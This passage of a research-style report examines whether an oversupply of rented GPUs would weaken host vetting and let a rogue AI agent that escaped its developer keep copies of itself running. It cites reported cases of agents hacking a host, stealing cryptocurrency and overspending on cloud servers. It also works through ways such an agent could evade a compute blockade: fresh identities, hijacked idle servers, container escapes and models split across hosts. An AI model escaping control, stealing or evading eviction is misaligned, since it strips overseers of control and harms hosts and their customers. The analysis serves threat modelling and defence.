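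The two prices are real H100 prices, from late 2024 and late November 2026, but the loss and the chances of refilling are invented. The table shows the threshold for each combination of price and refill chance.

| Price per GPU-hour | 20% chance of refilling | 95% chance of refilling |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 43% | 2.7% |
| $2.95 | 65% | 4.0% |

Idle capacity makes hosts less choosy about customers. If the chance of refilling a server stays the same, a lower price makes hosts stricter, because they lose less rent by turning a customer away. A rental price index is therefore a poor guide to how choosy hosts are.

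The 43% threshold is probably too high, because the formula assumes that a server the host can't refill at once stays empty for the whole month. If the host finds another customer after ten days, refusing the first one costs a third as much and the threshold falls to 14%.

### What the host doesn't lose

H includes only the host's own costs, such as unpaid bills, legal fees and the loss of other customers. If a customer uses a rented server to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. That harm affects the host's decision only if the host expects lawsuits, fines or bad publicity. The same is true of harm from a rogue AI agent.

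Without a specific warning, a host would also think it very unlikely that a new customer was a rogue agent. If it put the chance at one in a million, then with the numbers above, it would refuse strangers on those grounds only if it expected to lose at least $8.5 billion from a rogue agent in a glut, or $806 million in a shortage. No ordinary host has that much at stake, so hosts have little commercial reason to look for rogue agents in either market. A glut matters mainly because it may weaken fraud checks that could also stop an agent.

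When customers pay in advance, a bad customer might cost the host only $500, less than the $806 it would lose by refusing a customer even in a shortage. The host already has a financial reason to accept everyone who pays, so a glut would hardly change its behaviour.

### When is a check worth the trouble?

Before refusing anyone, a host must decide whether to ask customers for documents or a phone call, and asking will put off some honest customers.

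Suppose 100 strangers each want a server on the terms above, and two of them are bad. A document check would catch one, but five honest customers would go elsewhere rather than complete it. In the glut, catching the bad customer saves the host $11,475, which is the $20,000 loss minus the $8,525 that renting to them would have brought in. Losing the five honest customers costs about $42,600, so the check leaves the host about $31,000 worse off.

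In the shortage, the same check saves $19,194 and costs about $4,000 in lost rent, so the host gains about $15,000. A check that drove away only one honest customer would pay for itself in both markets. This suggests that hosts would keep quick automatic checks, such as a test charge on a card, during a glut. They would be more likely to drop slow checks, such as reviewing documents or asking what the machine is for.

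### What happened in GPU rental?

Direct evidence is thin. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same hosts' checks during the glut and the shortage.

According to an undated guide by Saturn Cloud, which sells software to AI teams, Amazon often took days or weeks to approve a request for H100s, while customers of neoclouds could typically sign up, add a payment method and start using GPUs within minutes. The guide lists H100s at SF Compute for $1.45 to $1.50 an hour, which suggests it dates from the glut.

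This difference is consistent with hosts vetting customers less when they have more idle machines, but it may have more to do with the type of company. Hyperscalers had quotas long before the glut, and neoclouds advertise partly on convenience.

During the shortage, hosts chose their customers more carefully and some stopped renting out single servers, as the formula predicts when a host can find another customer for any machine. But a host can prefer large, creditworthy customers without checking anyone's identity more closely.

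The best-documented increase in competition among sellers came in November 2026, when the market had begun to cool. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quoted the head of Liquid Compute as saying that Asian data centres with spare capacity were "trying to broker it into the US". Those data centres had good reason to be less choosy about customers.

Suppliers instead pressed neoclouds to be stricter. Chip sellers told neoclouds they wouldn't supply Nvidia GPUs if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's own limit was looser, allowing hosts to do just under half of their business with Chinese customers. Even that limit "will definitely hurt business", according to a cloud provider quoted in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict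 limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Nvidia also began asking neoclouds for lists of their customers, with the capacity each one needed, before allocating chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, attributes this to a report in The Information. Nvidia has not published the requirement and declined to comment.

A host that could lose its supply of chips by accepting the wrong customer has a very large H. This can outweigh the rent from filling an idle machine, so a glut doesn't necessarily weaken vetting. But Nvidia's power over hosts comes partly from the scarcity of its chips. A host with hundreds of idle GPUs has less need to buy more, so the threat of losing supply would probably deter it less in a deep glut. Nvidia would still have some financial influence, since Faisal reports that it has disclosed potential purchasing commitments to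 neoclouds of up to $32 billion, which depend on Nvidia's approval.

These checks may do little to expose an AI agent, because a customer who rents one server by the hour probably wouldn't appear on a list that a neocloud prepares before it receives the chips. Sellers can ask more detailed questions about bigger purchases. *Export-compliance KYC*, an online form from the seller Edgevana, asks for the buyer's registered address, everyone who owns 25% or more of the company, and what the hardware is for. The form takes about 15 minutes and needs a signer who can legally certify the answers, which an agent couldn't do itself. Edgevana cites US export rules, not market conditions, as its reason for asking.

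The shortage and the new export rules overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. If a host asked for more documents in December 2026 than in mid-2025, either could be the cause. Archived sign-up pages from the spring and summer of 2026 would give a cleaner comparison, because hosts were full by then but the November rule didn't exist yet.

### Do competing sellers bend the rules?

The most direct evidence that competition makes sellers more lenient comes from vehicle emissions tests. In New York State, private garages run these tests at a fixed price of about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages want the owner's repair business, which can be worth more than $2,000 a year per car. An owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the following year, so a garage has a reason to pass cars that should fail.

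In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed about 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. After adjusting for neighbourhood and for the car's make, model, age and mileage, they found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a garage was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in its pass rate. The average pass rate was 93%, so this is roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise fail. The rise seems to have been about three times as large for a garage's first rival.

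Several details suggest that the garages were cheating to keep customers. Garages that test only their owners' fleets, and so can't lose customers to a rival, did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby. The effect was concentrated among cars built before 2001, for which the rules make it easier to hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, and was close to zero for newer cars. But Bennett and colleagues warn that they can't be certain competition was the cause, because garages aren't placed at random.

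The rise per rival was about four times as large at new garages (0.29 points) as at established ones (0.07 points). New garages were stricter than established ones when they had few rivals, and more lenient only when they had five or more. If GPU hosts behave similarly, small hosts that have recently entered a crowded market would be the most likely to relax their checks.

The overall effect was small. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes in four years, or 0.14% of all tests. Earlier studies of an older kind of test estimated that garages passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Many garages evidently cheat even without a nearby competitor.

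The effect could be larger or smaller in GPU rental. The garages couldn't compete on price, so leniency was one of the few ways they could attract customers. GPU hosts can cut prices first, as they did during the glut. But a garage that passes a dirty car breaks the law and can lose its licence (New York revoked or suspended 175 inspection licences in 2010), while a GPU host that drops an optional identity check usually risks no penalty.

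The study also measures the number of rivals rather than idle capacity. GPU customers can choose between hundreds of hosts online in a glut or a shortage, so the main change over the cycle is how many of those hosts have a free machine. The New York results support the general idea that sellers relax checks to keep customers, but we can't infer from them how much a glut would affect vetting.

### Do sellers care who the customer is?

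Company-formation agents, who register companies for clients, also have a reason to skip checks. Criminals can hide money behind shell companies, which do no real business, so international standards require governments to be able to find out who owns a company. In practice, this means the agents have to ask for proof of identity.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether sellers vet less when they compete for customers. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a confidential company, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation agents in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of an official photo document, and 22% asked for no identification.

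An agent that registers companies can always register one more, so it never has to turn away one customer to serve another. In the formula, refusing a customer therefore always means losing the fee, as it does for a host with no one else to rent to. You would expect weak checks from sellers in that position, and the study found them. But it did not compare agents facing more and less competition, so it can't show that competition was the reason.

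Findley and colleagues assigned the versions of the email at random, so their study does show how agents reacted to different customers. The table gives the share of all emails that led to an offer that required no identity documents. The US and international samples were separate experiments.

| Version of the email | International sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 8.7% | 11.1% |
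| Signs of corruption | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Mention of penalties | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Offer to pay extra for secrecy | 6.0% | – |

Agents were more cautious about a customer who might be financing terrorism, but hardly reacted to one who might be laundering bribes. Mentioning penalties made a statistically significant difference only in the US, where the email named the Internal Revenue Service. The email to the international sample named the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering but doesn't prosecute anyone. Agents were probably worried mainly about getting into trouble themselves, as the formula assumes, though moral objections to terrorism could also explain part of the pattern.

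The results for the extra payment are less clear than the study's summary suggests. When emails offered it, the share that led to a demand for certified documents dropped from 18.9% to 14.2%, and Findley and colleagues conclude that many agents will break the rules for money. But the share that led to an offer requiring no documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, although this could be chance. The payment seems to have led some agents to accept weaker documents, but there is no sign that it made more of them drop identity checks altogether.

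Enforcement appears to work on agents who sell companies, even though they never run out of companies to sell. In several countries that regulate these agents, they asked for identification almost every time. On average, a customer had to approach about 25 agents in tax havens to get an offer without documents, but only eight in rich countries. The United States, which does not license these agents, was among the easiest places to get such an offer. This suggests that GPU hosts might keep checking customers during a glut if they expected the government to enforce a rule requiring it.

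### Do bad customers seek out lenient sellers?

A few lenient sellers can do a lot of damage if bad customers can find them. The market for internet domain names offers some evidence, because phishers, who imitate real websites to steal passwords, constantly need new domains. Like company-formation agents, registrars (the firms that sell domains) rarely have to turn away one customer to serve another.

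In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) studied 14,474 domains that phishers had registered. They grouped the domains into 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending, such as .com or .top, and estimated how the number in each combination varied with price, payment methods, checks and other features.

| Feature | Associated change in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Discount $1 larger | +49% |
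| Regular price $1 lower | +6.6% |
| Customers can open accounts or register domains automatically | +401% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% |
| Bank transfers accepted | –74% |
| Email or phone checked before purchase | –70% |
| Restrictions on who may register | –63% |

There are good reasons not to read these associations as effects. The model's 14 features don't include the total number of domains each registrar sells. A popular, cheap registrar would have more phishing domains even if phishers had no preference for it. The model also links free security certificates to 81% fewer phishing domains, although most phishing sites use such certificates. Registrars that give them away probably differ in other ways that the model doesn't include.

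A second model partly deals with this problem by comparing the phishing domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones. The differences are much smaller. Each dollar of discount raises the odds that a domain is malicious by 1.3%, and restrictions lower them by 19%. Discounts seem to attract phishers largely because they attract customers in general. The regular price and the payment methods don't clearly separate phishers from other customers. CADE's *ICANN’s new study examines attacker preferences in domain registration* gives average prices of $4.71 for phishing domains and $8.62 for legitimate ones, but that gap doesn't account for differences between sellers.

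The INFERMAL study looks at where phishers buy domain names. ICANN, the domain-name authority that funded it, describes the study's focus as attackers' preferences in *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025). The study doesn't examine why registrars choose their checks, so it can't show whether registrars weaken those checks when business is slow.

Still, Nosyk and colleagues also tested what registrars check, and the results fit the idea that sellers keep cheap automatic checks and drop slower ones. Of the 31 registrars that phishers had used, 26 sent a message to confirm the customer's email address, but only six checked that the phone number worked. Two blocked names that imitated a Facebook or Office 365 login page. When the researchers tried to buy facebook-login-page.company, one registrar automatically recommended the name for an official Facebook login page.

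Stricter rules at one seller can also drive bad customers to another. Nosyk and colleagues cite an earlier study of China's .cn domains, which found that spammers moved to other domain endings after the registry tightened its requirements and raised the minimum price from about $0.15 to $10. A rogue agent could likewise move to a more lenient host. But phishers may be more sensitive to price and convenience than an agent, because their domains soon stop working and they need many of them.

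### Could a glut make hosts stricter?

Fraud hurts more when profits are thin. At $2 per GPU-hour, a $20,000 loss would wipe out about seven months of profit from a fully rented eight-GPU server. That risk might lead a host to check customers more carefully, though a host close to bankruptcy might check them less because it has little left to lose.

Fewer people may also try to steal GPU time in a glut, because it is worth less when anyone can rent a machine cheaply. That would give hosts another reason to vet customers less. We can't say which of these effects is larger without figures on how much fraud costs GPU hosts.

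Lenders and large customers can also demand higher standards. But lenders mostly care whether the main tenant can pay, and large customers mostly care whether their own data is safe, so neither has much reason to ask who is renting a spare server by the hour. In September 2026, Nanos and colleagues reviewed 77 GPU clouds and gave only 19 of them one of their top ratings. They put another 15 in a new category for companies that, in their view, do the bare minimum. Hosts like these face less pressure from customers because they are less likely to have large corporate clients who could demand higher standards.

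A long glut could also remove the weakest hosts, or put them under owners with stricter rules. Voltage Park's purchase of TensorDock may have had that effect, though there is no evidence either way. About 40% of New York's new garages stopped testing within a year, but this did not solve the problem because others kept opening, and new garages responded most strongly to competition. New GPU hosts have kept appearing too.

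## What does a lower price buy a rogue AI agent?

A fall in H100 rent from $8 to $2 per GPU-hour cuts the monthly bill for one eight-GPU server from about $46,000 to $11,500. An agent that pays for its own computing therefore has to earn or steal much less to keep one copy running. But the agent's choice of model can change the bill by more than this fall in rent does. No published evidence shows an AI agent earning even $11,500 a month by itself. Several sellers now offer computing power to AI agents, though those that rent out whole machines still require an account.

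### The monthly bill for one server

The table shows the server's rent for 30 days, or 5,760 GPU-hours, at four H100 prices, and how long $100,000 would keep it running.

| Price per GPU-hour | Source of the price | Monthly bill | $100,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | Reported peak, 2023 | $46,080 | 2.2 months |
| $2.95 | Late November 2026 | $16,992 | 5.9 months |
| $2.00 | Resale markets, late 2024 | $11,520 | 8.7 months |
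| $1.70 | One-year contracts, October 2025 | $9,792 | 10.2 months |

An agent with little money couldn't have got the $1.70 contract price, because it required a commitment of about $119,000 for one server, with nearly $30,000 upfront. On-demand customers paid $2.20 to $3.00 in October 2025, or $12,700 to $17,300 a month for a server. The latest price of $2.95 is within that range, so a server rented by the hour costs at most about a third more now than it did late in the glut.

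Availability changed more than price. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, so an agent with $17,000 might not have been able to rent any. Some machines were still hard to get in the autumn. *Self-Hosting Guide* (Narahari, 2026), published by the GPU marketplace Akash, describes getting eight H200s from a single provider as "a real capacity constraint today, not a pricing one".

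### Which models fit on one server?

Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for many of the open-weight models of 2026 but not the largest. The table combines model sizes from Narahari with hardware requirements from Spheron's *Open Weight Frontier Model Showdown 2026* (2026). Both sources come from companies that rent out GPUs, but anyone can check the size of a published model.

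| Model | Size of weights | H100s to rent | Monthly rent at $2.00 | Monthly rent at $2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Under 80 GB | 1 | $1,440 | $2,124 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 156 GB | 4 | $5,760 | $8,496 |
| GLM-5.2, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 368–388 GB | 8 | $11,520 | $16,992 |
| GLM-5.2, official 8-bit version | 756 GB | 16 | $23,040 | $33,984 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 24 | $34,560 | $50,976 |

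The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Narahari suggests allowing another 20% to 40% for texts of moderate length. With that allowance, the compressed GLM-5.2 still fits on one server, and the Kimi K2.5 to K2.7 models barely fit. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists the Kimi models at a trillion weights in a 4-bit format, which comes to at least 500 gigabytes.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. It needs either three H100 servers with a fast network between them or a single server with eight B300s, which would cost about $62,500 a month at the late-November price of $10.85 per GPU-hour.

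These are all models that anyone can download. An agent that escaped from a leading AI company would run on that company's own weights, and these companies don't usually publish the size of their models. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the most capable models may need substantially more hardware. If such a model needed four servers, each copy would cost about $68,000 a month at $2.95.

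### How much would the agent have to earn?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give a condition for an agent to support itself. Over a given period, its expected revenue must at least equal its operating costs:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

A rogue AI agent's costs include running the model (inference), renting other machines and storage (cloud), tools, fees, and failed attempts (retries). If the agent rents its own GPUs, the rent is the main part of its inference cost. Lower rent doesn't reduce what the agent pays for tools or fees, and it only partly reduces the cost of failed attempts.

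The rental price matters most to an agent that is close to breaking even. If rent were its only cost, an agent earning $15,000 a month could afford an H100 server at $2 per GPU-hour but not at $2.95.

A lower price matters much less to an agent with ample funds. With $1 million, an agent could rent 21 servers for a month at $8 per GPU-hour, 58 at $2.95 or 86 at $2. Even 21 servers would let it keep copies with many different hosts. Such an agent is limited by how many hosts have a free machine and will accept it as a customer, which depends on how hosts vet customers and whether they act together to refuse it.

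Qu and colleagues add that to survive shutdowns, the agent must start new copies faster than others remove them. Cheap rent helps with this only if the agent is short of money. If it has the money but hosts keep rejecting its applications, a price cut won't speed up its copying.

### Cheaper models matter more than cheaper H100s

An agent that switched from Kimi K3 to DeepSeek V4 Flash would need 4 H100s instead of 24. That would cut its rent to a sixth, whereas the fall in price from $8 to $2 cut rents to a quarter. The agent would lose some ability. Narahari cites scores of 57 for Kimi K3 and 50 for DeepSeek V4 Flash on a broad index of model performance, and considers the gap significant for hard tasks that take many steps.

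Newer chips also make useful work cheaper, even though they cost more per hour. The Context's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek V4 can produce a million output tokens for $0.156 on a GB300 system. The estimate dates from June, before Blackwell rents rose steeply, so it may be too low now. Even if the cost of running a model of a given quality falls only sixfold a year, a tenth of Dylan Patel's estimate, it is falling faster than H100 rents did at any point in the cycle.

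An agent that can work with a published model may not need to rent a GPU, because it can buy tokens from a company that already runs the model. Narahari lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. At those prices, renting two H200s for $7.70 an hour saves money only for a customer who would use more than about 27.5 million output tokens an hour.

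A single agent that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping, and reads 50 tokens for every one it writes, would spend about $943 in 30 days, with $36 going to output and $907 to input. That is roughly a twelfth of the cost of renting an eight-GPU H100 server at $2 per GPU-hour. Qu and colleagues mention a similar figure for running the model MiniMax M2.5, about $1 an hour or $720 a month.

H100 rental prices hardly affect an agent that buys tokens, because the seller spreads the cost of each server over many customers. But the agent depends on a company that can cut off its access. An escaped model can't buy tokens to keep running on its own weights, because no seller offers that model. It has to find machines that it can load its weights onto, so the rental price matters more to it.

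### Can AI agents earn the rent?

Tests from 2025 suggested that AI agents were better at getting money and machines than at using them to survive. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results on RepliBench, a set of simplified versions of the tasks an AI system would need to complete to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing identity checks at financial services. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

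The models did best at obtaining money and compute. They had more trouble copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are a historical baseline, not an estimate of what current models can do.

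Evidence about real earnings is less impressive. Qu and colleagues cite a test on real freelance projects in which leading agents completed about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard, though that 2025 result is probably out of date too. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate it would make around $860 a month, which would cover an efficient model at $1 an hour but only 7% of the rent for an H100 server at $2 per GPU-hour.

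The most direct test of whether agents can support themselves is a Japanese experiment that began in March 2026. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, gave six AI agents $600 each and no task except to keep themselves going. The researchers also removed a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. None of the agents earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day.

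The first income came after 85 days, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent, sami, had written and put on sale. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5 would rent an eight-GPU H100 server for 19 minutes, compared with just under 13 minutes at $2.95.

In *Week 1* (2026), an agent that signs itself sami openlife reports that it began by publishing 32 articles, spending $101 and earning nothing. After GitHub, a code-sharing platform, banned its account, human collaborators gave it replacement servers. Masumori and colleagues say that people also created accounts and repaired failures for the agents, because phone checks and similar barriers assume a human user.

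The experiment probably understates what a determined agent could earn. None of the six agents ran on the strongest models now available, and the researchers didn't instruct them to maximise income. One agent spent its time composing more than a thousand pieces of music. As far as the researchers report, the agents also behaved legally, whereas a rogue agent might steal.

There is some evidence that AI agents may steal. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that an agent in a 2026 test took someone else's cryptocurrency to pay a transaction fee. It did so to finish an assigned task, not to support itself. Still, theft could bring in much more than selling essays, and the difference between $11,500 and $17,000 a month for a server would matter little to an agent that could steal large sums.

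An agent that breaks into machines pays no rent, so the rental price made no difference to the one that attacked Hugging Face. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) describes how that agent broke into a workspace at the cloud host Modal and used it as a base.

An agent can easily rent machines if someone has already given it an account. In May 2026, an agent whose operator had asked it to scan a hobby network chose and rented five large servers from Amazon, running up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. The servers had no GPUs, but the same sum would rent an eight-GPU H100 server for 17 days at $2 per GPU-hour. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that Amazon reduced the operator's bill to $1,894 and that the operator asked for donations to pay it.

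### Who sells computing power to AI agents?

Some hosts advertise to AI agents, or at least to the people who build them. Most of these offers rely on stablecoins for payment. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, such as USDC, which tracks the dollar. The table compares two GPU hosts with two sellers of other services.

| Seller | What an agent can buy | What it needs first |
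|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | Rented GPUs | API key |
| io.net | Rented GPUs | API key from an io.net account |
| GPU-Bridge | Individual uses of a model | No registration |
| Circle's marketplace | Online services, paid per request | No account or API key |

An escaped model needs a machine for its own weights, and both sellers of whole machines require an API key, a secret code that connects a program's requests to an account. The two sellers that don't require a key don't sell whole machines.

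Hyperbolic rents out GPUs that belong to many owners. Jasper Zhang and Yuchen Jin founded the company in 2022, and it had raised $12 million by December 2024, as McGrath reported in *AI company Hyperbolic raises $12 million in Series A funding round* (2024). Hyperbolic's announcement describes software that lets an AI agent choose a GPU, pay in stablecoins, rent the machine and log in "without human intervention". The company suggested that agents could rent GPUs to train themselves or to run swarms of other agents.

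According to Hyperbolic's documentation, the software gives an agent tools to rent a machine, check its balance and link a cryptocurrency wallet. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, includes these tools in its own software for agents and documents a setting for the API key. So the agent can handle each rental itself, but only through an account that somebody opened.

Hyperbolic's announcement is undated, but it probably dates from the glut, because it uses Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, as its example. Hyperbolic may have been looking for new customers because it had idle GPUs. But hosts evidently see AI agents as a promising market even without a glut, since io.net made a similar offer during the shortage. A March 2026 press release in The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire* promoted io.net's service for agents, with more than 10,000 GPUs in over 130 countries.

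According to the io.net guide *Agent Cloud*, if an account doesn't have enough credit for a rental, io.net replies with a bill in a standard format called x402. The agent can pay it in USDC and try again, without a person opening the account's web page. The minimum payment is $1.

GPU-Bridge has fewer barriers to purchase but offers a more limited service. *How to Build an Autonomous Agent That Pays for Its Own GPU*, a tutorial that promotes the service, shows an agent paying for each use of a model with no registration or credit card. Circle's *Agent Marketplace* lists services that agents can buy in the same way. Circle continuously checks sellers' wallets against sanctions lists, but buyers need no account, so the formal checks apply to sellers.

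No public figures show how many GPUs AI agents have rented through Hyperbolic or io.net, but their purchases elsewhere have been tiny. When Coinbase launched a marketplace for agents in April 2026, the average purchase was 31 cents, according to BlockEden.xyz. That would pay for about nine minutes on one H100 at $2 an hour.

Agent developers make larger claims. Conway Research's *automaton* is free software for an agent that is meant to pay for its own servers and copy itself. Its description includes the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." In February 2026 its creator, Sigil Wen, said that thousands of these agents were running and that they used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes (TBPN Digest, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0*, 2026). Without figures for what the agents earned, we can't tell whether any of them covered their costs.

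An API key shows that an account exists, but not that a person is supervising it. Before automatic payments, an agent would usually stop when its owner's credit ran out and nobody added more. An agent with its own wallet can keep topping up an account after the owner loses interest, as long as it has money and the host leaves the account open.

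## Does oversupply make a compute blockade harder to enforce?

Oversupply probably makes a compute blockade harder to enforce, mainly because more hosts have spare machines. Weaker vetting also contributes, but a blockade that needs every host to refuse would usually fail even if each one refused 99% of the time. A shortage is a strong defence only while nearly all hosts are full and few of their tenants sublet.

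### Is paying for compute easy to stop?

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argued that once an AI agent can pay for its own copies and adapt to avoid detection, it will probably be too late to remove it. If a GPU costs $1 an hour, an agent that reliably earns more than that can keep adding copies. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off eventually and persist, something like an endemic virus. Even restarting every machine at Amazon wouldn't be enough, because copies could remain on home computers and anyone with the model could launch it again.

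Readers of the essay disagreed about whether a rogue agent could be stopped from paying for compute. Some thought it would be hard to stop an agent from getting money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from spending that money on compute. They also thought that running more copies would make the agent easier to notice. Others replied that a blockade would have to control everyone who buys or rents an eight-GPU H100 server. They argued that an agent could recruit people to buy GPUs in shops or set up a fake AI start-up, and that some countries might keep lax rules to attract business. One reader had rented three such servers the week before without any know-your-customer checks.

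Even those who thought rogue agents would be hard to remove expected governments and companies to keep them from using most of the world's GPUs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as success. Limiting an agent to a few servers is far easier than leaving it with none. An agent with a few servers would have much less computing power than the leading AI companies, but it could still commit crimes and wait for a better chance to spread.

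### How idle machines could weaken a blockade

When GPUs are oversupplied, more hosts have a reason to accept a suspicious customer. Few would knowingly rent to a rogue agent. A host is more likely to receive a warning and not investigate it carefully, or never read it.

A glut also gives an evicted agent more places to go. If most hosts have a free server, the agent can apply to hundreds of them, and it needs only one to accept. Idle servers may also be easier to hijack, because a paying customer would probably notice an intruder using the GPUs and an idle server has no customer. Patel and colleagues found that many small neoclouds lacked even basic security certification in 2025, so hijacking could be practical for an agent that is good at hacking.

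Finally, obeying the blockade costs each host more in a glut. A warning will rarely describe the agent exactly, so hosts will also turn away honest customers who fit the description. In the earlier example, a host that wrongly refused ten month-long rentals of a server would lose about $85,000 in the glut and about $8,000 in the shortage.

A host that refuses to rent to a rogue agent bears the cost alone, while everyone shares the benefit. If the aim is to leave the agent without any machine, one host's refusal achieves nothing when another host rents to it. A host that expects this has less reason to refuse, so a blockade could collapse once hosts stop trusting each other to maintain it.

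### What happens if each host refuses 99% of the time?

Suppose 200 hosts each independently refuse the agent with probability p. The chance that they all refuse is p²⁰⁰, which is 13% if p is 0.99 and 0.2% if p is 0.97.

Even if each host has a 99% chance of refusing the agent, the blockade fails in most cases. For a 90% chance that all 200 hosts refuse, each could accept the agent only about once in 1,900 applications. The fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 97% still matters, because it triples the average number of hosts that would let the agent in, from two to six, and someone then has to find and remove three times as many copies.

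The real number of hosts is higher. Nanos and colleagues tracked 323 GPU rental providers in September 2026. If each provider refuses with probability 0.99, the chance that all 323 refuse is 3.9%. At 0.97, it is 0.005%. Some of these providers may not matter, since Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that many neoclouds on their wider list weren't ready for customers. But the count may also miss marketplace owners and subletting tenants.

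This version of the model assumes that every host has a machine available. A better version multiplies the share of hosts with a free machine, f, by the chance that such a host accepts the agent, a. The chance that the agent finds nothing among n hosts is then:

(1 − f × a)ⁿ

The table gives the result for 323 hosts. The shares and acceptance rates are invented to show how the two factors compare.

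| Hosts with a free machine | Each accepts 1% of the time | Each accepts 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.5% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 85% | 62% |

Availability matters more than vetting here. The blockade works more often than not when 5% of hosts have a free machine, even at the worse acceptance rate, and nearly always fails when 80% do, even at the better one. This suggests that a glut is dangerous mainly because more hosts have free machines, rather than because it changes how carefully they check customers.

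Only a severe shortage would keep the agent out, though. When half the hosts are full, it still finds one with room at least 80% of the time. SemiAnalysis found in 2026 that half the hosts it asked couldn't supply eight servers, but some of those may have had one available. Conditions were closer to the bottom row when on-demand H100s were sold out, but that lasted only from February to April.

### Do hosts really decide independently?

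Hosts can share warnings, which could greatly improve the odds that all of them refuse the agent. Suppose 300 of the 323 hosts receive an accurate description of the agent and always act on it, while the other 23 each refuse 97% of the time. The chance that everyone refuses rises from 0.005% to about 50%, assuming all of them have machines free. The number of hosts left to decide for themselves therefore matters as much as how careful each one is.

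Shared warnings can also cause hosts to miss the same agent. If the warning lists a payment account or network address and the agent switches to a new one, all 300 hosts may accept it. An agent can also apply to the same host several times under different names. The number of applications would then have to replace the number of hosts in the model, which makes the blockade look weaker.

### What if one host is too small?

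A small host may not have enough GPUs for an agent that runs on a leading AI company's model, but the agent could split the model between servers. For example, a model that fills 10 terabytes of memory could run on 20 eight-GPU H100 servers. If each server passes on 32 kilobytes for every token, an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second can carry about 30,000 tokens a second. That rate is probably enough, though the GPUs would be idle much of the time. Renting the servers would cost about $340,000 a month at the late-November price.

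Splitting the model across hosts would make it fragile, because any one host could stop it by removing its part. The agent would also need several hosts to accept it at once. If it needs three out of 200, it succeeds 32% of the time when each host has a 99% chance of refusing, and 94% of the time when that chance falls to 97%. A small decline in vetting makes less difference when one host is enough, because the agent already succeeds 87% of the time when each host has a 99% chance of refusing.

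Some agents don't need to rent GPUs. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents like OpenClaw, a program that runs on an ordinary server and sends its requests to a model elsewhere. Such an agent can copy itself by moving only about 50 kilobytes of text files, which takes about a second. A blockade by GPU hosts wouldn't stop it, so the companies that sell access to the model would have to cut it off.

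### How quickly would hosts have to evict it?

Letting in a copy of a rogue agent is a smaller failure if the host soon removes it. The number of copies then grows only if the agent starts new ones faster than hosts remove old ones, as Qu and colleagues point out.

Suppose each copy applies to 20 hosts a day and can pay for any machine it is offered. In a glut where 80% of hosts have room and those hosts accept 3% of applications, each copy gains a machine about every two days. Hosts would have to evict the average copy within about two days to keep the number of copies from growing. In a shortage where 5% of hosts have room and accept 1% of applications, each copy gains a machine every 100 days, so hosts would have about 100 days to evict it.

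These figures probably exaggerate the agent's speed. At 20 applications a day, a single copy would have tried all 323 hosts in just over two weeks and would need new identities to continue. Copies would also compete for the same machines, and most agents would run out of money. Still, an investigation team that could contain an agent during a shortage could lose track of it during a glut.

Eviction can also fail for technical reasons. Some hosts put several customers on one server and separate them only with software partitions called containers. Patel and colleagues warn that hackers regularly find ways out of containers, and that an intruder might then reach other customers' data or even other servers. In September 2024 the security company Wiz found one such flaw that affected more than 35% of the environments it examined. If a rogue agent had escaped its container, closing its account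 wouldn't be enough to remove it. The host would have to check the rest of the server, and perhaps neighbouring servers, while other customers were using them.

### Does a shortage make the blockade work?

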